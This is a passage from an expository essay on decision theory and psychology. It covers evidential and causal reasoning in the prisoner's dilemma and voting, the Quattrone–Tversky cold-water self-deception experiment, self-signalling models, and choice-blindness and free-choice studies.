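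It also isn't clear that the participants made a mistake. An evidentialist with Dawes's probabilities would value B at 1/3 · 70 = 23.3 and choose A, while expecting most others to do the same. Someone who just had a hunch in favour of A and assumed that others shared it would give the same answers.

Other experiments show that people generalise from themselves more than Dawes's argument allows. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory and later estimate how many people would agree with each. Compared with the published figures, the students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they agreed with themselves, with an average correlation of 0.16 between agreeing and overestimating. Using themselves as a reasonable sample would explain higher estimates for those statements,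 but not a greater tendency to overestimate. Neither warning the students about the bias nor showing them the correct figure after each estimate reduced it. In a third experiment, the bias persisted even when participants had the unanimous answers of 20 randomly chosen people.

Vanberg predicted that the effect would disappear if people played the same game repeatedly and saw what others did. Krueger and Clement's feedback doesn't quite test this, because each correct figure was about a different statement. But the 20 unanimous answers are harder to reconcile with rational updating. Even if someone starts with no idea of the share, her own answer is only one of 21, so it should barely matter.

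### Projection as a reason to cooperate

Krueger came to think that the habit is nevertheless useful. In *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012) defend evidential reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma and argue that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond as they do. A player who thinks most people will match her choice, whichever it is, is in effect choosing between likely mutual cooperation and likely mutual defection, and a selfish person would prefer mutual cooperation.

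Critics call this magical thinking, since she can't influence the other player. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, reply that she needn't believe she can. Her choice is evidence of what most others will do, just as any sample is evidence about a population. The 2012 paper distinguishes two correlations. Across pairs of players who have already chosen, the correlation is zero, because they act independently. But within one player's mind it is positive, because she expects more cooperation from the other player when she imagines cooperating than when she imagines defecting.

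The distinction won't persuade a causal theorist, and it doesn't help a player who has already learned as much from noticing her inclination as she would from her choice.

As a theory of what people actually do, projection predicts that cooperation will vary with the payoffs, and pure self-interest doesn't. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* points out that cooperation does vary in this way. For example, if mutual defection paid 30 instead of 10, defecting would still be dominant, so a strictly selfish causal theorist would still defect. But an evidentialist with Dawes's probabilities would now value defecting at 40 and cooperating at 33.3, and so would switch to defecting.

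Some other evidence is harder to interpret. Krueger and his colleagues found that people who project more also cooperate more. But Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, describe experiments in which the influence seems to run from cooperation to projection. Participants projected their own traits onto a partner more strongly when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In another of their studies, people who expected a joint task to succeed projected only if they heard that their own characteristics would be responsible for the success, which looks more like self-flattery than statistical inference.

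Projection can also lead people to the wrong choice. In the volunteer's dilemma, ideally exactly one person accepts a smaller harm so that both avoid a larger one. Krueger and colleagues asked 250 students to imagine taking one electric shock if they volunteered, none if only the other person did, and two if nobody did. When the other person was someone very close to them, 87% volunteered, though the pair would do best if each volunteered with a probability of 75%. When the other person was a superficial acquaintance, 68% volunteered, compared with a benchmark of 50% for selfish players. Generosity alone could explain the extra volunteering. Still, an evidentialist who used Dawes's figures would make the same mistake, because she would expect 1.33 shocks if she held back and only one if she volunteered. If her partner also volunteered, they would take two shocks between them when one would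 have been enough.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi build this kind of reasoning into game theory. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player's act is the best response to what the others do, and her beliefs about them don't depend on her own act. In an *evidential equilibrium*, each player has a rule for inferring what others will do from what she does, and she picks the act that is best given the beliefs she would infer from it. The equilibrium is *consistent* if those beliefs turn out to be true.

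If both women are certain that the other will match their choice, each compares a payoff of 50 with one of 10 and cooperates. Each is then right about the other, so the equilibrium is consistent. If both use Dawes's figures, they also cooperate, but each gives the other's cooperation only a two-thirds chance when it is in fact certain, so the equilibrium is evidential but not consistent. In the special case where no player infers anything from her own act, the consistent equilibria are the Nash equilibria.

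The theory is attractive mainly because it would explain why so many people cooperate. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite a typical rate of about 50% in laboratory experiments. On the British game show *Golden Balls*, 55% of players cooperated when the stakes were above £500 and 74% when they were lower. In another study, 56% of prison inmates cooperated, compared with 37% of students. Dhami and al-Nowaihi conclude that players are a mixture of evidential and causal reasoners.

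They also argue that a dislike of inequality can't explain these rates. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 2 and defecting on a cooperator pays 3. A person would then prefer to cooperate with a cooperator only if the parameter for how much that person minds being ahead is above 0.67, and an early set of estimates put 90% of people at 0.60 or below. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, and with the 50 and 60 used here, the same formula gives only 0.33. Later estimates that they quote put 40% of people at 0.60. That is close to the 36% of Rubinstein and Salant's players who said they liked mutual cooperation best, so ordinary preferences may explain much of the cooperation in this game.

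Nor do cooperators' high expectations of cooperation from others show that they reasoned evidentially. Cooperators in Vanberg's model also have high expectations, though nobody in it takes their own act into account when deciding. Dhami and al-Nowaihi don't claim that evidential reasoning is fully rational, so their account is too weak to support Krueger's defence of cooperation. They describe such reasoning as a heuristic or bias that people apply automatically, without noticing, and can suspend only with considerable effort.

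### Embezzlers and voters

Neal thinks both players should defect. In his version, Alice and Sue have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last minute, each can cancel the other's payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Both are completely selfish, and neither will face any consequences. With these stakes, evidential theory favors cooperating even if the two choices are only barely correlated. If Alice started out thinking that people were equally likely to cooperate or defect, she would have to see nearly 1,000 similar people choose before the theory favored defecting.

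Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player as a rather poor simulation of her. Neal sees an important difference, because Newcomb's predictor forecasts what one particular person will do, whereas Sue is no better a guide to Alice than to any other embezzler of the same sort. He therefore compares the dilemma to his impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, where every box has the same contents. If embezzlers from one population pair off at random, cooperators do worse on average than defectors, whatever share of them cooperate, because both groups meet the same mix of partners.

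Cooperators can do better than defectors only if there are several groups and people play within their own group. For example, suppose there are two towns of 1,000 people, with the same payoffs of 50, 10, 60 and 0.

| | Cooperators | Average payoff | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town where 90% cooperate | 900 | 45 | 100 | 55 |
| Town where 10% cooperate | 100 | 5 | 900 | 15 |
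| Both towns | 1,000 | 41 | 1,000 | 19 |

In each town, defectors get 10 more than cooperators. Across all the towns, however, cooperators get on average more than twice as much as defectors, because most of them live among other cooperators. By evidential theory, a woman who didn't know which town she came from should cooperate, since she would value cooperating at 41 and defecting at 19. Once she knew her town, she should defect, whichever town it was.

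Neal says that defecting is right in both situations, because a player can't choose her town. He thinks the feeling that something is wrong with this is a moral intuition, which doesn't belong in a story about people who care only about themselves. An evidentialist can reply, as Ahmed did about Newcomb's problem, that a player who doesn't know her town faces a different decision from one who does. But real players rarely know so little. Someone who has lived in a town for thirty years has a fair idea of how its people treat strangers, and her own choice in one game should hardly change that idea. The gap would then be far below the 20 points needed for cooperation here, although it could easily be large enough for Alice and Sue.

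Voting has the same structure with many more players. One vote almost never decides a large election, so a selfish person with anything else to do seems to have no reason to vote. Ahmed considers the possibility that people vote because they take their own decision as a sign that others on their side will vote too. Neal replies with a case where a person's decision to vote is a sign that the other side will turn out. A conscientious woman supports the liberal candidate, but she knows that most conscientious people are conservatives. She has little idea how many of them will vote, though she expects conscientious people to decide much as she does. She can't infer from her own choice what more impulsive people will do.

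Suppose there are 400 conscientious people, 70% of them conservative, and her voting raises her estimate of their turnout from 50% to 60%. She should then expect 28 more conservative votes and 12 more liberal ones. Under evidential theory, she should stay at home because voting would be bad news for her candidate. Under causal theory, she may also have to stay at home, but only because the trip isn't worth the trouble. If the polling station were next door, causal theory could require her to vote.

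She knows her type and her politics before she decides, but her choice is still informative because she doesn't know how people of her type will act. The advice to stay at home rests on the same reasoning as the advice to cooperate, but it is much harder to accept. This supports Neal's suspicion that evidential theory is appealing in the prisoner's dilemma partly because cooperating is also the decent thing to do.

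## The cold-water experiment and later tests of how people read their own acts

Neal invented the conscientious voter who stays at home because her own vote would be bad news. Psychologists have looked for real people who act to get good news about something they can't change. The best-known attempt, *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), used a tank of cold water. Quattrone and Tversky suspected that people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome even when the acts don't help cause it.

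### Two types of heart

In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water as long as they could bear it, once before exercise and once after. They thought they were helping with a study of athletics. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), they lasted only 30 or 40 seconds the first time.

Between the two trials, the students rode an exercise bike and heard a short lecture on life expectancy. The lecturer described two types of heart, one linked to heart disease and early death and the other to a long, healthy life. Half of the students heard that people with the better heart can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that they can stand it for less time. The experimenters had made all of this up but tried to make it believable. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe a medical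 setting and charts of how long people with each type of heart live.

On the second trial, most students' tolerance changed in the direction they thought was healthy. Those who believed endurance was a good sign tended to keep their arms in the water longer, and those who believed it was a bad sign tended to give up sooner. Both groups had done the same exercise and had the same practice with the cold, so these can't explain why their tolerance changed in opposite directions.

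The experimenters then asked the students whether they had deliberately changed how long they held out. As PsyBlog reports, 29 denied it and nine admitted it, though many of the nine said the water had changed temperature. About 60% of those who denied it concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

The comparison between deniers and admitters involves very few people, since the percentages correspond to roughly 17 of the 29 deniers and two of the nine admitters. If denial had nothing to do with what the students concluded about their hearts, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Some deniers were presumably telling the truth, since not every student's tolerance shifted in the healthy direction.

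Still, the pattern makes sense. According to the Stanford University News Service, Tversky later told a colloquium on self-deception that denying one's own efforts was "an essential step" towards concluding that one was healthy. To see why, suppose that the lecture the subjects heard was true and that 500 of 1,000 people have the better heart. After exercise, tolerance rises naturally in 350 of them and in 150 of the 500 with the worse heart. So someone whose tolerance rose naturally has a 70% chance of having the better heart.

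Now suppose that the other 500 people grit their teeth and stay in longer anyway. All 1,000 now beat their first time, and half of them have the better heart, so beating one's first time is no longer evidence of a better heart. But a woman who knows that she had to grit her teeth should put her chance of having the better heart at 30%, because she is one of the 500 whose tolerance didn't rise naturally, and only 150 of them have it. Her chance would have been the same if she had taken her arm out when she first wanted to. Knowing her natural limit screens off her endurance from her heart, just as the craving screened off smoking from the gene.

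A student who knew exactly what she was doing would therefore have had no reason, on either evidential or causal theory, to hold out longer, because the extra seconds hurt and bring no good news. This makes the experiment weak evidence that people follow evidential theory. Holding out makes more sense for a student who can't tell where her natural limit is, because she, like one of Demski's robots, can still learn something from how long she lasts.

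### Four thousand votes and one vote

In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Each student imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties, each with 4 million supporters, and 4 million independent voters. In one theory, the two parties' supporters turn out at equal rates, so the independents decide the result. In the other, the independents split evenly, so the party that gets more of its supporters to the polls wins. These details come from Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an old set of anonymous notes by graduate students that comes with a warning about its accuracy.

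Students who had read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote. Quattrone and Tversky point out that a student's own vote has the same causal effect under both theories. Its value as a sign differs, however. Suppose deciding to vote raises a student's estimate of turnout among Party A's supporters by a tenth of a percentage point. Under the second theory, she should expect 4,000 more votes for her side, only one of them her own. Under the first, both parties' supporters turn out at the same rate, so the extra votes cancel out.

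It isn't clear that the students were reasoning this way. According to the notes, those who had read the second theory were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. If a student thinks her vote will *make* other people vote, she is following causal theory with a false belief about what her vote causes. The phrase "voter's illusion", from Quattrone and Tversky's subtitle, fits that mistake better than it fits evidential reasoning, which needn't involve an illusion.

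A student who reads that people like her will decide the election might also feel that she ought to do her share, and so be more willing to vote without inferring anything from her own choice. A different worry in the notes is that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a hypothetical questionnaire. The students in the cold-water experiment at least had to put up with real discomfort.

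### The value of a good opinion of oneself

In 1995 Bodner and Prelec proposed a model for behaviour like that of the students in the water. They call it *self-signalling*, because the agent both sends and receives a signal about herself. She has a characteristic, θ, that matters to her and that her acts can reveal, but that she can't discover by introspection. She assigns a probability p(θ) to each value θ might have, and these probabilities make up her self-image. The function v(θ) measures how pleased or upset she would be to discover that θ was the true value.

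When she chooses x, her self-image changes from p(θ) to p(θ | x). The resulting gain or loss is the *diagnostic utility* of the choice:

diagnostic utility = Σ v(θ) · p(θ | x) − Σ v(θ) · p(θ)

The second sum is the same for every option, so it can't affect which one she prefers. Writing θ° for the true value and u(x, θ°) for the ordinary satisfaction she gets from x, the total value of an option is:

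V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ · Σ v(θ) · p(θ | x)

The number λ is the weight she gives to what the choice reveals. At λ = 0 she cares only about the outcome. In the cold-water experiment, θ is the student's sensitivity to cold, u is the unpleasantness of x seconds in the water, and v is the relief or anxiety of finding out how sensitive she is.

Suppose a woman who has quit smoking is offered a single cigarette at a party. The pleasure of smoking it is worth 3 to her. She thinks she is equally likely to have a strong or a weak will. Learning that her will is strong would be worth 20 to her, and learning that it is weak would be worth 0. In her experience, 10% of strong-willed people and 60% of weak-willed people accept a cigarette in this situation. Let λ be 1.

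| | Pleasure | Probability of a strong will | Value of her self-image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 3 | 14% | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Declines | 0 | 69% | 13.8 | 13.8 |

She declines, as she would for any λ above about 0.27. Her self-image was worth 10 before the offer, and declining raises its value by 3.8.

But she may realise that weak-willed people also want to think well of themselves, and that many decline for this reason. Suppose that only 20% of weak-willed people accept because of this motive, while strong-willed people behave as before.

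| | Pleasure | Probability of a strong will | Value of her self-image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 3 | 33% | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Declines | 0 | 53% | 10.6 | 10.6 |

She still declines, but her self-image improves by only 0.6. She now declines mainly because accepting would be bad news. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec make a similar point about what people say about themselves. If a person is fully aware of how self-deception works, her statements may have no effect on her beliefs, yet she may still feel compelled to make them.

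They illustrate this with a doctoral student who told her friends over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. She had been in the programme for about six years and had nothing to show for it. When a friend replied that she would never finish, she threw her drink in his face. She may have believed what she said, partly because she had said it so often. Or she may have known how bad her prospects were and made the announcement as a kind of ritual, in which case the friend's mistake was to say aloud what she already knew.

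### Do people know that they are trying?

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks a student can try to keep her arm in the water longer, and sincerely deny it, without one part of her mind hiding something from the rest. On his account, the students' desire for a long and healthy life led them to want to believe that their hearts were healthy. The same desire led them to try to shift their tolerance, and also to believe that they weren't trying. They needn't have intended to deceive anyone, just as a heavy coffee drinker can find fault with a study linking coffee to cancer without intending to deceive herself.

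Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that the coffee drinker is only interpreting evidence that someone else produced, while the student in the water is producing her own. To shift her tolerance in the right direction, some part of her must register both when she would naturally have stopped and when she actually stops. They therefore divide the mind into a mechanism that selects acts and another that draws conclusions from them. An act's diagnostic value can influence the first mechanism without the second detecting that influence.

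This reply shows that the student needs some information about her natural limit, but it may not show that she has a belief about it. She could find the pain a little easier to bear whenever bearing it seems to be a good sign. Tversky's own description was similarly modest. He compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't pass all the essential information to the production department, and said self-deception is more often a failure to transmit information than a direct contradiction between two beliefs.

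Other studies support the finding of the cold-water experiment. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite research in which people adjusted their answers to personality questionnaires, and the amounts they pledged to charity, to fit a favourable picture of themselves. In unpublished work by Dhar and Wertenbroch, consumers would pay relatively more for a virtuous food, such as apples, when the alternatives included indulgent ones like cookies. Picking an apple is a sign of self-control only if something more tempting was available. Consumers would also pay relatively more for an indulgent food when every option was indulgent and choosing one therefore revealed no lack of self-control.

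Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also ran their own experiment, in which participants competed at sorting things into categories and repeatedly assessed how well they were doing. These assessments couldn't improve performance, but they could raise a participant's hopes of winning. Self-deceptive judgements appeared reliably, and their extent varied with the money at stake. The most confident participants deceived themselves moderately, which fits the idea that a person who goes too far stops believing herself.

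None of these results shows that people reject causal decision theory. The student's endurance can't improve her heart, but it can cause her to feel relieved, and a causal theorist who cares about her own peace of mind can count that relief like any other effect. In the cold-water experiment, students could want both relief and for their act to be a sign of a good heart. To separate these motives, an experimenter could tell students that a drug would make them forget the second trial as soon as it ended. A student who wanted only relief would then have no reason to hold out, while one who wanted the sign would have as much reason as before.

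### A treatment for baldness

Students who deny trying regard their endurance as something they have observed about themselves. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) suggest that people normally see their choices differently, and that when they deliberate they use a simplified model of what causes what and imagine each option as an intervention. If so, they would not take an act as a sign of its usual causes. This resembles Glymour and Meek's proposal, except that Sloman and Hagmayer are describing how people think.

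Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, tested the theory in four experiments. The first two gave participants scenarios in which an act and an outcome were correlated. They based their choices on the causal structure behind the correlation, not on the correlation alone.

A finding discussed at the Stanford colloquium shows why reasoning from causes and reasoning from correlations can lead to different choices. Researchers had reported that balding men have more heart disease, and one theory was that male hormones cause both. If so, treating baldness won't protect a man's heart, though it might if baldness itself damaged the heart. The correlation could be the same in both cases, so only someone who considers the causes will want the treatment in one case and not the other. The philosopher Kent Bach suspected that the correlation would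 lead some men who hadn't minded being bald to start treating it. Hagmayer and Sloman's results suggest that most people who know about the hormones wouldn't, at least when they think it through.

Choosing by causal structure doesn't show that people think of their choices as interventions, because a smoker who relies on the tickle defence will also smoke when the correlation comes from a common cause. Hagmayer and Sloman's third and fourth experiments tested this more directly by comparing choices with interventions, and participants treated the two similarly. The results also suggested that participants used causal models to work out what to expect from each option.

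### How common is the gene?

Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested the theory further. They described situations where an act and an outcome have a common cause, and asked participants for probabilities when a person had deliberately chosen the act, when an intervention had imposed it, and when it had only been observed. In their first experiment, they also varied the base rate, which in a situation like the smoker's is the share of people who carry the gene.

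The smoking survey can show what the answers should look like. In the figures below, only the number of carriers differs from before.

| | Cancer risk if 20% carry the gene | Cancer risk if 80% carry the gene |
|---|---|---|
| An observer sees someone smoke | 51% | 86% |
| An observer sees someone abstain | 16% | 55% |
| An intervention makes someone smoke or abstain | 26% | 74% |

If a choice is an intervention, the risk should be the same whether the person smokes or abstains, but it should still be much higher in a population where the gene is common.

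Saito and Shimazaki's participants gave similar estimates for chosen acts and interventions, as the theory predicted. Their estimates for choices also did not reflect the differences in base rate. In a second experiment, which varied how strongly the cause produced its effects, participants ignored the common cause altogether. Saito and Shimazaki think the theory predicts this insensitivity, because they interpret the theory to mean that people use only the structure of a causal model and disregard its numbers.

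This supports Hagmayer and Sloman's account of how people think, but it makes the thinking look less sophisticated. An ideal reasoner who sees herself as intervening remembers the gene and concludes that her choice is no evidence about it. The participants may have just stopped thinking about the gene once they were asked about a choice. Both ways of reasoning lead to smoking, but they can lead to different decisions about the treatment that is worth having when the risk is above 60%. If 80% of people carry the gene, the ideal reasoner would take the treatment, while someone who ignored how common the gene was might wrongly turn it down.

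A small betting study gives a more favourable impression of how people read their own acts. In *Causal Reasoning in a Prediction Task with Hidden Causes*, Ortega, Lee and Stocker had five people bet on the colour of balls drawn from boxes they couldn't see into. A hidden cause affected the draw, and an event was evidence about that cause if players only watched it happen, but not if they had brought it about themselves. Players could intervene about half the time, and a scoring rule rewarded them for betting in line with what they believed.

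Four of the five made bets that fitted the correct causal model, so they distinguished what they had done from what they had seen. The fifth treated even events she had only watched as interventions, which is the opposite of the mistake the deniers in the water seem to have made. Five people are too few to show how common either mistake is, but the study shows that people can learn the distinction from experience when they have a reason to get it right. However, the players' interventions were independent of the hidden cause, so success at this game can't settle the dispute over whether a smoker's decision is independent of her genes.

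### Fast, or 12% faster

At the colloquium Tversky said that the "urgent question" for psychologists in his field was what conditions allow people to deceive themselves. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer answer that they think people sometimes intervene but prefer to regard the act as an observation, because that supports a flattering conclusion. People can do this only if their surroundings are imprecise enough to let them see the act either way.

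In four experiments, researchers asked participants to track dots as quickly as they could. They told some that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves only when feedback on their performance used vague terms rather than precise values.

For example, a woman might believe that fast people are clever and make a special effort on her second attempt. If the screen shows that she was "fast", she can easily suppose that this is her natural speed. If it shows that she was 12% faster than last time, she will find it harder to avoid asking what changed, and the obvious answer is that she tried harder. She can then no longer take her speed as a sign of cleverness, just as the woman who knew she had gritted her teeth could not take her own result as a sign.

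The experimenters made the result vague, though, not how much control people had over it. A vague result would make self-deception easier even for someone who had no thoughts about control, because "fast" is easier to interpret in one's own favour than a number. The experiments clearly show that precision makes self-deception harder, but they are less direct evidence that it does so by making people recognise their acts as interventions.

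Sloman and colleagues' explanation fits the cold-water experiment well. Nobody knows to the second when the cold becomes unbearable, so a student could hold on a little longer and sincerely think she had stopped when she had to. Those who blamed the temperature of the water were using another vague fact. But none of the later studies repeated the cold-water test, so they can't confirm how many people deny trying or what deniers conclude about their hearts.

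Vagueness about whether an act is a choice also helps to reconcile the two groups of findings. When people choose between clearly described options in a scenario, there is little doubt about who is choosing, and they seem to reason from causes. Keeping an arm in cold water is partly something a person does and partly something she undergoes, so she can treat her endurance as evidence without believing that her deliberate choices are evidence. If so, the deniers and Hagmayer and Sloman's participants could follow the same rule and differ only in whether they see what they are doing as a choice.

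### Good works and predestination

How people reason doesn't settle how they should reason. Saito and Shimazaki's participants ignored how common the cause was, which is an error in working out the risk under both evidential and causal theory. People can make that mistake, so they could also be wrong to treat their choices as interventions, or as signs. At most, the experiments affect the probabilities that an agent should use. For example, someone who learns that most people strain to appear healthy should give less weight to a long time in the water as a sign of health, whichever theory she follows.

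Researchers who agree about what the students did have disagreed about whether it was rational. Tversky thought that they had deceived themselves. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the philosopher who organised the colloquium, rejected the idea of self-deception and saw "two irreducible forms of rationality" at work. One is acting now to produce benefits later, as when someone gives up smoking for her health. The other is acting now to provide evidence of a salvation that is already settled. Dupuy thought this could be equally valid, especially for people who can't know the causes of what will happen to them.

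His model was the Calvinists that Max Weber described, who believed that God had chosen some people for salvation at birth and that nothing they did could change his choice. They still found it essential to do good works, as a sign that they were among the chosen. Tversky and Quattrone argued in a 1985 article that a Calvinist may even have a stronger motive than a Catholic to behave well. A Catholic's fate depends on the total of his good and bad deeds, and he can always confess, whereas a single sin can show a Calvinist that he isn't saved.

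The student in the water has to hide her effort from herself, because her endurance is a sign of a healthy heart only if she isn't forcing it. A Calvinist who thinks that God gives the chosen a will to do good has no need to deny his effort, because it is part of the sign. He could know exactly why he was being good and still take comfort from it. His case is therefore much closer to Newcomb's problem, and a causal theorist would say that he should sin if he would enjoy it, since God has already chosen.

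## Experiments on how well people know their tastes and forecast their choices

A student who lasts a few seconds longer in cold water may not know how hard he is trying, but he probably knows that he doesn't like the cold. The tickle defence works only if people know far more than that about their beliefs and desires before they choose. Psychologists have tested this sort of self-knowledge by asking people to explain choices they have just made and to forecast future ones.

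### The wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

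The participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we also count people who said at the end that they had noticed. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had unlimited time, which helped a little. But even when people had unlimited time and the two faces looked very different, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

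Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a photo of a blonde woman might say they liked the dark hair of the woman in the photo they were now holding. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those and explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

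Faces are hard to remember and describe, so the same group used jam and tea instead. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. Each shopper rated both samples in each pair, chose one, and was asked to try it again and explain the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn them over and serve the rejected sample.

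| How the shopper detected the swap | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Objected at once | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Said afterwards that she had noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Said only that the sample seemed different the second time | 12.4% | 11.5% |

Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps. They could apparently tell the samples apart, since those who missed the swap rated the jams and teas as easy to distinguish, as shoppers did when there was no swap. Half of the shoppers expected to take home the product they chose, but this didn't make them more alert. In the tea test they detected 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% for shoppers who expected no gift.

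Hall and colleagues conclude that a choice can't simply reveal an underlying preference if people will accept the opposite outcome as what they wanted. But a shopper might have known that she liked the apple jam better, and then trusted the jar more than her memory. The experiment doesn't show that she misread her taste when she chose, which is when the tickle defence requires her to read it correctly.

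The explanations people give are more worrying for Eells's defence. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose classic 1977 article questioned what people can report about their own mental processes. A woman who praises the grapefruit she rejected can't be reporting why she chose as she did. If her true explanations sound the same as her false ones, neither she nor anyone else can tell them apart by how they sound. People who invent reasons this easily may miss some of the desires that the defence requires them to know.

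In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) induced the reverse mistake. Participants very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they seemed to have reached them through the wrong movement. They apparently inferred what they had chosen from what their hands had done, much as an observer would.

### People who noticed and said nothing

In these experiments, people count as blind if they don't report the swap, but some may notice it and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for such people by adding a memory test and measuring pupil size with a camera, since pupils tend to widen when a person is surprised.

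In the first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer. Eight times per person, the computer then showed the photograph they had not chosen. They had five seconds to look at it before explaining their choice. Afterwards the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. A second experiment with 23 people used black-and-white faces.

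| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly identified as swapped | 3% | 9% |

Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned the swaps, yet on average they identified 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to making up reasons for them. Other participants who stayed silent at first often thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps, including swaps they didn't report.

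This is strong evidence that participants' silence doesn't show they missed the switch, at least on a computer. It is weaker evidence about the card trick, where participants can't put the switch down to a computer error and would have to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Grassi and colleagues think this would make people even more reluctant to speak up. The card trick might also make people more inclined to doubt their own memory, since photographs don't normally change in someone's hand.

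The memory test also has a weakness, because someone who is told that there were swaps may work out which pairs were affected from her memory of the pictures, without having noticed anything at the time. The widening pupils count against this explanation, but they show only that participants registered something, and an earlier team had attributed the widening to mental effort. The first experiment also didn't quite test taste, because participants had to guess which photograph had received the higher rating in a competition. They were therefore remembering their answer to a question about other people's opinions.

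For faces, over two thirds of the unreported swaps remained unidentified. Some of these were probably cases of real choice blindness, but it seems to depend on how forgettable the options are and how little people care. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85% of the swaps. A smoker's craving is more like the chocolate than a stranger's face, so these experiments give her little reason to doubt that she likes cigarettes, but more reason to doubt her account of everything else that went into the decision. The eight people who knowingly made up reasons weren't blind to the swaps, but their explanations were no more accurate than those of people who were.

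### A choice as a second measurement

An older line of research also has people rate items and then choose, as the shoppers did, but uses these steps to test whether choosing changes what people like. In the *free-choice paradigm*, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call this spreading, and they long took it as proof that people talk themselves into liking what they have chosen.

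Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading can appear even if nobody's tastes change, as long as rankings are noisy measures of taste and people tend to choose what they like.

Suppose 100 people rank 15 prints, and all of them put a Monet seventh and a Chagall ninth. In truth, 50 of them prefer the Monet by four places and the other 50 like the two equally, but haste and inattention have made both groups report a two-place lead for the Monet. When they choose between the two prints, the first 50 all take the Monet and the other 50 split evenly, so 75 take the Monet and 25 take the Chagall. If a second ranking reflects their true tastes on average, the results will be as follows.

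| | People | Monet's lead at first | Monet's average lead later | Shift towards the chosen print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the Monet | 75 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Chose the Chagall | 25 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average shift is one place, even though nobody's liking for either print has changed. The shift appears because the choice separates people by a difference in taste that the first ranking missed. Adding a control group that never chose doesn't solve the problem if researchers drop the 25 people who chose against their first ranking, as was common. The other 75 still show an average shift of 0.67 places, while the control group shows none.

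The same mistake can arise with a second choice. In a 2007 experiment, four-year-olds picked one of two stickers they seemed to like equally, then chose between the rejected sticker and a third. They took the rejected one only 37% of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting it had made them like it less. Chen and Risen point out that 50% was the wrong figure to compare this with. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose each child has a slight order of preference. A child who takes A over B has one of three orders: ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of these, so if all the orders were equally likely to begin with, children should choose B only 33% of the time even if their tastes don't change.

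Chen and Risen tested their objection by asking some people to choose after the second ranking, so that the choice couldn't have caused any shift between the rankings. In their first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. In the second study, all 100 participants knew for certain that they would receive the print they chose.

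| | Average shift, choice before second ranking | Average shift, choice after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second study | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

A large part of the shift therefore existed before anyone had chosen. In the second study, the earlier choice increased the shift by one place. Chance alone would produce a difference like this about 6% of the time, so the choice may also have changed people's tastes.

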